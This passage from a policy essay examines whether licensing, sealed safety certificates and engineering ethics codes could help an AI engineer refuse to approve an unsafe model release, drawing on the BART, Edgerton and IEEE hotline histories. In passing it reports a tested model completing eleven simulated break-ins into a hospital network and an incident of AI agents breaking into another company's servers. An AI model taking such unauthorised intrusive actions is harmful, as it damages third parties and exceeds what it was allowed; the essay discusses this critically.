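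He did not explain why, but his readers offered reasons. One asked how anyone could control the engineers when people can download a model made anywhere in the world. This is a serious objection to licensing hobbyists but a weaker one to licensing the staff of companies like Ruth's, because few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and those that can have offices and payrolls that a board could find. Another reader thought licensing suited slow-moving fields with agreed best practices, because exams in a fast-moving field would test skills that engineers no longer used. That objection is harder to answer, since an exam on AI safety written in 2023 would have been a poor guide to Ruth's job.

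Choi raises the further concern that requiring a licence would shrink the workforce while other countries compete in AI. He suggests admitting people already in the field based on their degrees. That would ease the shortage, but it would also license the people whose competence Sharma doubts.

The older complaint about licensing is that professions use it to keep out competitors and raise their prices. Sharma concedes that some licences are hard to defend, such as those for American cosmetologists, who need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she thinks the evidence against licensing in general is thin, and notes that even its harshest critics accept it for some services, especially those whose quality customers cannot judge. She argues that AI is one of these services.

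She also proposes remedies, starting with lay members and non-practicing engineers to balance the working engineers on the board. The government would fund the board properly, because overworked medical boards let poor doctors keep practicing, and would make its disciplinary process transparent. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards. She adds that the Supreme Court has already exposed licensing boards to antitrust claims. However, the 2015 ruling concerned a state board of dental examiners, and it is unclear how much it would restrain a federal board like the one she proposes.

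These remedies mostly address a profession that exploits its customers, but in AI a few employers might capture the profession. Sharma herself reports that more than twice as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into academia in 2021. Many of the engineers qualified to sit on the board would therefore work for companies whose products it governed, and the lay members would need those engineers to explain the tests. Such a board might keep newcomers out. It might also settle on standards that its members' employers already met, and then no standard would support a refusal like Ruth's.

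### Research that needs no licence

Sharma would license the practice of AI engineering but not the science. Engineers who explore the technology in research labs or loose open-source communities would need no licence, because they are not building systems for the public. She compares them with medical researchers, who are not treating patients.

The distinction works less well for frontier developers, where research and product development often involve the same model. Ruth's company trained its model before it had a product to sell. If a licence were required only when the company prepared a commercial release, unlicensed staff could make most of the decisions about what the model can do. The licence would also not cover some accidents that can happen without a commercial release, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers.

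The exemption for open-source work also creates a problem for Sharma's own example, because Meta might argue that the board has no authority over engineers who publish a free model. She could reply that Meta is not a loose community and that its models serve its business. A board could adopt that reading, but Congress would do better to write it into the law. The law could, for instance, require a licence once a model reached a certain level of capability, whether or not anyone outside the company could use it.

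### No agreed pass mark

Sharma accepts that AI has no complete standards, but replies that no profession does. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A profession can still set minimum standards and forbid the worst practices, as the basic errors in the Covid tools suggest. She is right about this much, since a board would not need a full theory of AI safety to discipline an engineer who made up a test result.

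Ruth's problem is different, because she has tested the model competently and needs to know whether the result is acceptable. If the true rate of break-ins were two per hundred, the company's limit, and the attempts were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 tests of a hundred attempts would produce eleven or more break-ins. The model has almost certainly exceeded the limit. But she cannot determine from this calculation whether the limit was right, or how a real hospital network compares with the simulated one.

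Her manager disputes those points, and the field has no agreed answer. Choi notes that NIST acknowledged a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" in its framework for managing AI risks and left thresholds to human judgement. Choi is optimistic about consensus because the leading companies use similar methods, but engineers who agree on how to train a model can still disagree about how dangerous it may be.

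### When AI writes the code

A licensed engineer must control the work she approves, which becomes difficult when AI does most of it. Suppose AI agents let each engineer at a company produce 40 times as much code as before. An engineer who still checked all her code herself would have 90 seconds to check a piece that once got an hour.

Professional bodies have so far kept human engineers responsible for work done with AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) advises that engineers remain responsible for the final decision and must hold AI-assisted work to the usual standards. In the United States, NCEES has a position statement on the responsible use of AI. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shared it with the state's licensed engineers, though Idaho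 had not adopted the statement into law or rule. The web page for an October 2026 event, NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, describes a working group still gathering views on liability and the use of AI agents.

The law can easily hold an engineer responsible for work she seals but did not produce. A Missouri court held Jack Gillum responsible for drawings by another company's staff, and it could have done the same if a machine had drawn them. But an engineer may not be able to check a machine's work thoroughly enough to deserve that responsibility, in which case her seal would only identify someone to punish.

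But the share of code that AI writes may matter less than it seems when a model is released. According to Choi, a model's behaviour comes mainly from its data and training, and very little of it from handwritten code. Ruth found the eleven break-ins by testing the model and then reading the logs, and could not have found them by reading code. The case would be harder if AI agents had also designed the test, run it and summarised the logs, because she would then have to rely on their account of the result.

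### Bills that license someone else

Recent bills have mostly covered organisations or products rather than individual engineers. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that members of the House of Representatives released on 4 June 2026. The Act would license independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI systems. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists two Virginia bills on such organisations, HB 797 and SB 384.

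Hawaii's *SB 2923* (2026) would bar companies from deploying an AI product in the state until they submit proof of its safety to a new state office. The bill went to committee in January 2026. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls laws enacted in Tennessee and Idaho AI professional licensing laws. These laws prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals but do not license the people who build the chatbots.

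A state that wanted to license AI engineers might also face federal resistance. Under an executive order issued in late 2025, federal agencies must look for burdensome state AI laws. NSPE notes that the order left professional licensure unchanged, but a new licence aimed at AI companies could easily attract the agencies' attention.

Licensed auditors would have a clear advantage over licensed employees because Ruth's manager could not fire an auditor. But they would know less, since an auditor would learn of the eleven break-ins only by repeating the test or getting the company's files. NSPE's advice to the budget office would combine the two approaches by putting a licensed engineer in charge of the outside check.

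### A sealed release

Sharma's rule about final approval, NSPE's advice and the practice of civil engineers suggest what a law on sealed releases would need.

1. The company could not release a model without a safety certificate under a licensed engineer's seal, and the industrial exemption would not apply. To cover dangerous research, the law could require an earlier seal before the model acted outside a closed test environment.
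2. The engineer would take responsible charge before testing began and approve the limits in advance. Nobody could then raise the limit from two break-ins to twelve after seeing the results.
3. The certificate would identify the exact version of the model and its safeguards, report every failed test and state which checks AI systems had carried out. A later change to the model or safeguards would need a new seal. NSPE already argues that upgrades deserve the same care as the original launch.
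4. Specialists could seal their own parts, such as the hacking tests, but one engineer would answer for the whole. Otherwise each specialist could assume that another had checked the connection between them, as happened with the walkways.
5. An engineer who refused to seal would file her reasons with the board. Anyone who sealed the release in her place would have to answer those reasons in writing.

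The fifth requirement goes beyond Sharma's and NSPE's proposals, but without it a manager could keep asking engineers until one agreed. The system might also lead cautious engineers to refuse too often, because a board punishes engineers for approving dangerous models but rarely for delaying safe ones. The written exchange would help with this too, because a second engineer could overcome a weak refusal by showing what was wrong with it.

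Under such a law, Ruth could not pass off eleven break-ins on Thursday as a known limitation, because she would already have sealed a limit of two. Her manager could still turn to a colleague, but he would have to explain in writing why the result was acceptable and put his own licence at risk. He might be willing to do that in good faith, but probably not by six o'clock. The release would probably slip past Friday, but the company could still dismiss Ruth for delaying it.

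## What ethics codes require and whether they change decisions

Even without a new law, Ruth has professional duties because she accepted the IEEE's code of ethics when she joined as a student. Other societies have written codes for similar work. All these codes put the public good or public safety first, but they differ on what an engineer must do when her manager disagrees with her about a danger.

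### What four codes ask for

Members of the IEEE agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". This duty applies even if the danger is only possible and nobody has broken a law. But the clause does not specify who must be told. Ruth could argue that she complied as soon as her manager knew about the eleven break-ins. A stricter member could reply that warning only a manager who wants to ignore the danger hardly counts as disclosure.

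NSPE's code is more precise. Its rules on overruled engineers and on approving documents closely match those of the licensing boards. A further clause, included in EZ-PDH's commercial training course *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, covers employers who insist on substandard plans. The engineer must not complete, sign or seal the plans, and must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. Withdrawing is riskier for an employee, who may lose her job, than for a consultant, who loses a client.

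NSPE also has a Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on anonymised cases. The board firmly rejected an equipment feature that would defeat a regulation by interfering with pollution monitoring, calling it "wholly inconsistent" with the code. It is less definite about how far an engineer must pursue a danger that she has already reported. When an engineer warned a town supervisor, who agreed to look into the matter and then did nothing, the board said that no "black and white standard" applied. NSPE reports that in another case the board approved of an engineer who had asked the state whether granting a permit could violate the registration law. Ruth could not do the same, because she has no licensing board to ask.

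The ACM code of ethics (ACM, 2018) calls for "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess those risks frequently or not deploy it. Computing professionals must report to "appropriate parties" any issue that might result in major risk. A more general clause requires them to report signs of danger, and says whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders do not act. Under the same clause, a professional should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can themselves do harm.

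Under ACM's code, an individual's ethical judgement should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment. This permits refusal even when the public is not in danger, but it does not require anyone to refuse.

The older *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, written by ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, contains the closest match to Ruth's approval form. It requires engineers to approve software only if they have good grounds to believe that it is safe and passes appropriate tests, and to disclose dangers to appropriate people or authorities. The code uses the word "shall" but softens it with "as appropriate".

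| Code | Reporting a danger | Refusing the work | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Commands prompt disclosure | Implied by the duty to put safety first | Not specified in the clause |
| NSPE | Commands it once someone overrules the engineer and endangers life or property | Commands it for documents that fall below standard | Employer or client, and any other appropriate authority |
| ACM | Commands it for major risks; permits whistleblowing if leaders do not act | Permits it | "Appropriate parties" |
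| ACM and IEEE-CS | Commands it, "as appropriate" | Commands it for software the engineer has no good grounds to think safe | Appropriate people or authorities |

### How ACM enforces its code

ACM's publications show how one professional society handles ethics complaints. Under ACM's procedure in 2022, an individual could file a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged breach. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics could also start a case.

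The chair decided whether to take up the complaint and could offer the member a confidential way to put things right. Otherwise, the chief executive or a delegate could interview both sides and examine the documents. If the chair then found a breach, the member could accept the penalty or ask for a hearing before ACM's governing council or, if both sides agreed, three of its members. The full council could impose a penalty only if three-quarters of all its members voted for it. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM.

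The committee finished updating this policy in March 2024, according to the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (Wolf, 2024). ACM now sends appeals to a separate committee instead of its president.

Few people use the procedure. A 2023 article in Communications of the ACM reported five to ten complaints a year under the code, two to five of which were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM received about 100 complaints a year about plagiarism and other publishing offences, so it polices its members mainly as authors. The figures do not show how many complaints, if any, concerned an unsafe product. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but "It didn't happen a lot". Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reported that ACM now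 mainly wanted to talk to people about their decisions and help them repair any harm.

ACM might decline a case like Ruth's. Its 2022 procedure let it decline any complaint, including one in which another organisation had "a more substantial interest" or one already the subject of legal action. Her employer could plausibly claim such an interest in a dispute over its own product. Even a successful complaint would not help her much, because ACM says it cannot redress harm to individuals, only breaches of its policies. The procedure did treat retaliation against someone who reported a breach in good faith as inconsistent with the code. ACM could therefore punish a manager who was a member, but it could not make the company rehire her.

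Expulsion is also a mild threat to most AI researchers, because they do not need to belong to ACM to work. A ban on publishing could hurt a professor who needs papers for promotion. It would matter much less to an engineer whose company keeps her results secret, and ACM does not run the largest machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS. A draft policy that ACM put to its members in 2023 would have let it inform a member's employer about a serious breach. This might worry someone who had deceived her employer, but Ruth's company would already know about her signature because it asked for it.

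Wolf also reported that the ethics committee was exploring how to apply the code to people outside ACM. ACM's only sanction against them would probably be to bar them from its events and publications.

### An experiment with 168 developers

Weak enforcement would matter less if reading a code were enough to change what engineers do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

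Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers randomly chose about half of them and told them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven scenarios and chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online or from an earlier study of business students. Two resembled real scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software that made its diesel cars pass emissions tests.

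The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the background material.

The Volkswagen scenario is the most relevant to Ruth because it is about getting an unsafe product past a test. Among professionals who had seen the ethics code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not seen it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the code helped.

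Knowing about the scandal may have helped more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software, and the students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. The researchers suggest teaching developers to connect their own decisions with notorious cases. That seems worth trying, but the study did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

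The experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56, the true gap in a given scenario had to be at least about 27 percentage points for an 80% chance of detection, even before the correction for testing eleven scenarios. In the scenario about the responsibility to report, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the same action, compared with 59% of those who had not. The gap among students was about as large and in the same direction. These differences could easily be chance, but the experiment would usually have missed a real effect of that size.

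The comparison was also a demanding test of the code, because the other group had just read that their company valued strong ethical standards. Participants reported what they would do at an invented company, with no manager waiting for them to sign off and no unvested shares to lose. An engineer who gives the ethical answer in a questionnaire might act differently at work. She might also ignore a code in a questionnaire but cite it at work when she needs an argument.

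McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of simulated decisions that found fewer unethical choices where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that a code alone will change engineers' decisions much, but it does not show that codes are useless.

### Shared language and cover for a refusal

The best argument for codes is that they help engineers voice objections they already have, even if the codes change no one's mind. Luegenbiehl and Davis wanted these engineers to be able to object as members of a profession. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* describes a young programmer who, after reading ACM's 2018 code, knew "what to tell my boss" if the boss made a similar request again. The programmer apparently already knew the request was wrong, and the code provided something to say about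 it.

This anecdote comes from a supporter of the code and leaves out how the boss took the answer and whether he asked again. The experiment could not test the idea either, because nobody in it had to refuse an order.

There is some discouraging evidence on whether codes supply a shared language. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment knew that ACM had a code of ethics. If Ruth's colleagues were similar, about six in ten would not know that the code she was quoting existed. The language may have spread since then. Wolf reported that IFIP, an international federation of computing societies, had adopted ACM's code, but that does not mean working engineers have read it.

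Defenders also hope that codes will give courts a standard. For example, a dismissed engineer might cite a code as evidence of public policy, and court judgments would record whether the argument succeeded.

Employers could make codes more useful by adopting them. ACM encourages organisations to use its code when they write their own policies, and suggests that people raise concerns more readily when they expect to be rewarded. If Ruth's company had adopted the code, her manager would find it harder to call her refusal a personal objection, because she would be following company policy.

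### Reporting a danger without betraying a confidence

The IEEE's code is the only one of the four that Ruth has clearly accepted. Refusing to sign would not break it. Signing would be harder to defend, even with the result recorded as a known limitation, because the hospitals would not see the form.

The danger clause conflicts with Ruth's contract, which makes the test results confidential. IEEE's clause does not explain what to do about an employer's secrets, but the other codes offer some guidance. ACM tells computing professionals to protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's regulations or the code. Ruth may not be able to show that anyone has broken the law. But her company's test plan allows two break-ins, and her manager wants to release a model that completed eleven, so the exception for breaking the organisation's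 regulations seems to apply. Even then, ACM tells her to disclose the results only to "appropriate authorities".

The NSPE code bars members from revealing an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code authorises it. It also requires them to notify an appropriate authority when someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. Both codes therefore give Ruth an argument for contacting a public authority with the power to act, but not much support for sending the logs to a newspaper.

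An engineer's employer has not agreed to her professional society's code of ethics, and the code does not change her contract with the employer. The society can decide not to punish her for breaking a confidence, but it cannot stop her employer from suing or dismissing her for it.

On Thursday afternoon, Ruth could ask the safeguards team what it has planned, since ACM's warning about misguided reports is sensible. If the answer does not reassure her, she could write to her manager that she cannot approve the release, quote the IEEE clause and ask him to send the result to the company's safety committee. The message would reveal nothing outside the company and would record that she had objected on professional grounds. Her manager could still ask a colleague to sign instead. If Ruth gave in and signed, the IEEE could discipline her only if it found out, and everyone who knows about the form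 works for the company.

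## How engineering societies treated members who spoke up

If a company dismisses an engineer who refuses to sign off on work, the IEEE could take the engineer's side. It supported four engineers in the 1970s and then set up a system for helping others, but later withdrew much of it.

### Three engineers and a train control system

Around 1963, the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), a public body, began building a rail network across three Californian counties, with trains that would run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. A consortium of three engineering firms directed the work, and in 1967 Westinghouse won a $26 million contract for the train control system. Stephen Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* reconstructs what happened next from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles. Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University,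 campaigned for the three engineers named in the title and is not a neutral witness, but he asked BART's managers for their side and they declined to give it.

Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer who had worked for BART since 1966, thought nobody was properly overseeing Westinghouse. BART left the job to the consortium, which was not set up to do it either. Hjortsvang spent ten months with the Westinghouse group responsible for the control system and came away with serious doubts. He sent his superiors five memos, the first in April 1969. In one he predicted that, once the system was fully operating, a fault would stop a train every three and a half hours on average.

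Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with Hjortsvang from 1971, wrote similar memos. He got vague replies and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, monitored the contractors who installed and tested the equipment. He thought that BART and the consortium were supervising the tests badly and that BART's announced opening dates were unrealistic. His managers did not act on his concerns either.

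In November 1971 the three confidentially gave written material to Daniel Helix, one of BART's twelve directors. Helix circulated a report to the whole board and then told the press. At a public meeting in February 1972, a consulting engineer presented the criticisms, and the consortium and Westinghouse answered them. The board backed its managers by ten votes to two, or eight to two by another account.

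The managers then worked out who had talked to Helix. In early March they told the three engineers to resign or be dismissed. The engineers refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons or an appeal.

BART carried its first passengers in September 1972. Three weeks later, on 2 October, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command, and a train that should have been slowing down for Fremont station sped up and overran it, injuring several passengers. BART says the accident led to a redesign of its train control. Several independent studies, including one by a panel of distinguished engineers for the California Senate, broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns. These studies are better evidence that the engineers were right about the supervision of the whole project than the accident, which came from one short circuit.

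### The society that charged its own chapter

Bruder was a licensed engineer and a member of the California Society of Professional Engineers (CSPE), which is part of NSPE. Just before the board meeting, he phoned CSPE's president, William Jones, and asked for support. Members of the society's local Diablo chapter reviewed the engineers' claims and confirmed the essential points. After the dismissals, Jones tried to reach BART's general manager but never got through. He did speak to BART's chief engineer, who was surprised that the society took an interest.

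CSPE did get the engineering investigated. It sent the state senate a report in June 1972, and the Diablo chapter circulated a petition for an inquiry. The legislature's staff started from the report and found several instances of mismanagement. But neither the staff nor the petitioners mentioned the dismissed engineers. CSPE took first steps towards a court case on the engineers' behalf but went no further.

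In November 1972, according to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, some CSPE officers, including Jones, charged the society's Diablo chapter with unethical behaviour over its investigation, citing a rule in their ethics code against criticising other engineers. CSPE's board rejected the charges and commended the chapter for protecting the public. But by the end of the year the society had withdrawn from the affair, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the consortium's firms.

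Roy Anderson, one of the chapter members who had reviewed the claims, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) whether engineering societies, as they then stood, could protect engineers who acted on their professional ethics. He concluded that "the answer probably is no". CSPE had the expertise to check what Bruder told it, but getting him his job back would have taken a long fight with a project that employed some CSPE members. A society that depends on its members' goodwill is poorly placed for such a fight.

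### The brief and the settlement

The three engineers sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and a violation of their constitutional rights. The constitutional claim would be difficult for Ruth to bring against a private company. Blankenzee also accused BART officials of discouraging other employers from hiring him. In *The case of the three engineers vs. BART*, Friedlander (1974) thought the suit might set a historic precedent. Friedlander reported that Hjortsvang saw going to Helix as a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and thought the worst thing Helix could do was go public.

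The IEEE became involved through its Committee on Social Implications of Technology (CSIT), which published Unger's account of the case in September 1973. The following March, the committee unanimously asked the IEEE's board of directors to intervene on behalf of the three engineers and to set up a permanent way of supporting others like them.

The board agreed to file an *amicus curiae* brief, a submission to the court from someone who is not a party to the case. The IEEE filed it in January 1975 and took no position on who was right about the trains. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, the IEEE asked the court to admit professional ethics as evidence and to read into every engineer's employment contract an unwritten term that the engineer will protect public safety. An employer who dismissed an engineer for protecting the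 public would then have broken the contract.

Employers never agreed to engineers' ethics codes, and this argument was a clever answer to that basic weakness. If the court had accepted it, it would have treated BART as having agreed to the most important part of the code simply by hiring engineers.

But the court never ruled on it. Shortly after the IEEE filed the brief, BART offered to settle, and the engineers accepted. The settlement was reportedly $75,000, about 8% of what they had claimed, or $25,000 each before legal fees if split equally. They were short of money and unsure of winning, and they had damaged their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. Unger reports that the brief is credited with the settlement. The timing is consistent with that, but BART was also facing a trial and may have had other reasons to settle.

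The engineers took one to two years to re-establish their careers. In 1978 CSIT gave them its first award for outstanding service in the public interest, which came with a certificate and $750 each.

### Virginia Edgerton and the police computer

Virginia Edgerton turned to the IEEE before she lost her job. In early 1977 she became senior information scientist on a New York City project to build PROMIS, a system that would give prosecutors information about their cases. That spring she learned that PROMIS would run on the same computer as SPRINT, which the police used to find the nearest patrol car within seconds of an emergency call. She worried that the extra load would slow SPRINT down, and she found no sign that anyone had studied the problem.

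Unger reports in *Virginia Edgerton* that Edgerton's supervisor, the project director, disagreed with her, gave no technical reason and told her to drop the matter. She asked the IEEE for advice. When the director also rejected a memo calling for a study, she sent a memo to the committee of senior city officials in charge of the project. The director dismissed her immediately for going over his head. He said that the police department's computer staff were already discussing the issue, but the city cited no reports and named nobody who was working on it.

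Edgerton phoned Walter Elden, an IEEE volunteer, who referred her to Unger, according to ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*. Unger and two other members of CSIT investigated. They gave city officials a chance to contradict her and brought in a consultant, who said that such questions were hard to answer and that a study seemed reasonable. The IEEE's new Member Conduct Committee then reviewed the case. Both groups found that the IEEE's code fully justified what she had done and that her employer's treatment of her was unjustified.

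For both groups, the important facts were that Edgerton, a qualified professional, had judged a study necessary for public safety and that a manager had overruled her without hearing the arguments. They didn't have to decide whether SPRINT would have slowed down, which Edgerton had never claimed to know. Ruth would benefit from the same approach, since she cannot prove what the model would do to a real hospital either.

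In 1979 the IEEE's board approved support for Edgerton, and she received the second CSIT award. The finding cleared her name among engineers who heard about it, though the Member Conduct Committee left publicising the case to CSIT. The finding had no legal force, and the city offered her no appeal in which she could have used it. She later started a small company selling data processing services. The city never put the extra load on SPRINT's computer, but Unger could not establish whether her warning was the reason.

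### A support procedure that few members used

Members of the IEEE's board wanted a committee that would only discipline members who broke the code. The board responsible for the IEEE's activities in the United States wanted the committee to help members whose jobs were at risk because they had followed the code. In 1978 the two sides agreed that the Member Conduct Committee would do both. An early draft, *Proposed procedures for IEEE support of ethical engineers* (1977), included advice for engineers who expected trouble and aid for those whose employers had already punished them.

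IEEE's *Policies* (2017) set out the later version of the procedure. An engineer submits a notarised request with the evidence, the employer's name and the relevant parts of the code. The events must be no more than two years old. The ethics committee then has 120 days to investigate, unless IEEE's president grants an extension. The committee must get a waiver from the engineer before it contacts the employer. It must also send the employer a letter saying it does not intend to bargain over pay or working conditions as a union would.

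If the committee thinks the request has merit, it reports to the board of directors. The board may then publish comments in support of the engineer or take part in a court case, but it can also do nothing.

After the Edgerton case, the support procedure went almost unused for 18 years. Unger thinks this was probably because the IEEE hardly told anyone about it. The committee also used its disciplinary powers only once in that period.

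In January 1986, Robert Lund and other managers at Morton Thiokol overruled the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned Lund in a memo the previous July that a failure of the booster seals could cost lives. Boisjoly later testified to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, was isolated at work and left the company. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society, gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988.

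Boisjoly received the award two years after the launch. A procedure like the IEEE's, which allows 120 days for an investigation, would also have been too slow to help that night. At most, a society could have helped him with what happened afterwards.

### The hotline

In August 1996, the IEEE's new ethics committee opened a hotline that offered faster help. Unger chaired the committee in 1997 and 1998 and answered many of the inquiries. In *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support* (1999), he explains that engineers mostly wrote by email and that a volunteer usually replied within a few days. The volunteers gave no legal advice, never told anyone what to do and did not speak for the IEEE.

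In one case, an engineer had found a misplaced valve in his company's infant respirator that could expose babies' lungs to dangerously high pressure. Another engineer worked on intensive-care monitoring software in a group so far behind schedule that it planned to cut back on testing. A third said he had lost his job for insisting on legally required emergency exit lights.

The volunteers sometimes told people that their employers seemed to have treated them badly, but that this would be hard to prove and they should probably look for other work. In two cases they suggested a formal request for support. Both times the Member Conduct Committee recommended support and the IEEE's executive committee approved it, which had not happened since the Edgerton case.

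The IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline in August 1997, after a year. The insurance committee had called it too risky, and the IEEE's lawyers feared a lawsuit. According to Unger, nobody consulted the ethics committee.

Unger had already asked other organisations about their experience. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had about as many members as the IEEE, took more than 7,000 calls a year on its ethics hotline, and no lawsuit had ever resulted. Even one year of 7,000 calls without a lawsuit would suggest that the rate was probably no higher than about one lawsuit per 2,300 calls. The IEEE was getting one or two inquiries a week, so it could have expected at most about one lawsuit in 20 years.

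That estimate assumes the two kinds of call are equally risky, which they may not be. Many of the engineers were accusing an employer, and the employer might sue whoever had encouraged them. A closer comparison is the American Association of University Professors, which had advised professors about problems at work for decades. It had not faced a lawsuit over that advice either.

Insurance was also available. The executive committee's own task force obtained quotes of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover and recommended reopening the hotline immediately. In February 1998 the executive committee rejected the recommendation after a closed session with the IEEE's lawyer, from which the president excluded Unger. The treasurer called the policies unsatisfactory but did not explain why.

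The ethics committee had also planned a fund of voluntary contributions to help engineers who got into trouble for following the code. The IEEE's lawyer thought it might endanger the organisation's tax-exempt status and advised asking the tax authorities for a ruling. The committee agreed, but then met the objection that the request might lead the authorities to look into the IEEE's other activities, and the plan went no further.

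### Fear of lawsuits and other explanations

Engineering societies did have some reason to fear the courts. In 1982, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, the US Supreme Court held a society liable under antitrust law because volunteers acting in its name had used an interpretation of one of its safety standards to damage a competitor's business. The society paid $4.74 million in damages and legal costs, by Unger's figures.

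Unger cites *Hydrolevel* to show that the IEEE was already taking a larger risk by writing technical standards than by letting volunteers give advice. Insurers charged so much to cover the standards work that the IEEE went without. Unger does not say that the case made the IEEE nervous about its volunteers. The outcome of *Hydrolevel* also depended on volunteers appearing to speak for their society, which the hotline's volunteers took care not to do.

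Others have suggested political reasons. IEEE SSIT's *Remembering an Ethical Engineering Advocate* describes the reforms as "too much, too soon" for the board. In ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, Elden gives his personal view that managers and members sympathetic to business led the change. That would fit what happened at CSPE, whose members also included employees of the firms under criticism.

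These accounts come from people who lost the argument, and *Unger has incorrect perception of IEEE* (Argintar, 1999) disputes Unger's. But the IEEE made it hard to tell the other side. Its executive committee refused to release the task force's report, and 20 years later, according to IEEE Spectrum's volunteer-written timeline of missing milestones, the board had still not published its reasons.

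### What a member can ask for now

The award continued after the hotline ended, and in 2001 it went to Salvador Castro, the engineer in the respirator case, according to IEEE's *Ethics and Ethical Support*. On paper, the right to ask for support also remained. The IEEE bylaws (2022) still allow the board to help engineers and scientists whose livelihoods are in danger because they followed the code, as long as the help is limited to "issues of ethical principle".

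In practice, the IEEE had restricted that help long before. In 2005 the board added a sentence to the ethics committee's operations manual that kept the committee out of disputes between employees and employers. According to a former chair of the committee, staff had been screening requests for help since the early 2000s, and some may never have reached the committee.

In 2017 a group of volunteers that included Unger and Elden tried to reverse this. *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs* (Elden, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) called for the IEEE to restore both advice and support. The group argued that the restriction was invalid because the bylaws outrank the manual. They seem to be right about the ranking, but it may not help them much, because the board that added the restriction can also amend the bylaws.

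The IEEE now runs a reporting line, but only for complaints about its own business and activities. In its current FAQ, the IEEE states that it will not accept reports about members' employers, and that members who want help with an employer "should seek their own counsel or consult their employers". IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) did not include that advice, but the line was already limited to complaints about members, staff and people taking part in IEEE activities.

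The other American societies are not an obvious substitute, because ACM does not redress harm to individuals and managers can ignore the opinions of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review.

The IEEE could not help Ruth by Friday. It takes seven to ten business days to review a report made through its reporting line, and would reject one about her employer anyway. If the company dismissed her, she could still send the ethics committee a notarised request. If she sued, she could ask the IEEE to file a brief like the one it submitted to a Californian court in the BART case in 1975. The board might well refuse, even though she would be asking it only to repeat its argument from that case, not to judge her test results.

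## When the law protects refusal

BART settled before a court could rule on the IEEE's argument about engineers' contracts. In the same years, other courts were deciding whether an employer could dismiss an at-will worker for refusing to do something harmful. Most states now recognise the public-policy exception to at-will employment.

Most of the early cases involved employees who refused to break the law. *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), a decision of the Supreme Court of New Jersey, recounts that a California appeal court in 1959 let an employee sue after he lost his job for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. In 1980 the California Supreme Court did the same for a worker who had refused to help fix retail prices. But in 1977 Alabama's courts rejected a suit by a woman who said that a hospital had fired her for refusing to falsify medical records.

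An engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous product has a harder case, because selling the product may be legal. She has to show that selling it is still against public policy, and she may have little to cite except her profession's code of ethics.

### Pierce and the saccharin

Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In the spring of 1975 she was the only physician on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. It contained saccharin, which some people suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months. Everyone except Pierce later decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently on orders from the marketing division.

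Pierce said continuing would break her Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned the following month, believing he was about to demote her.

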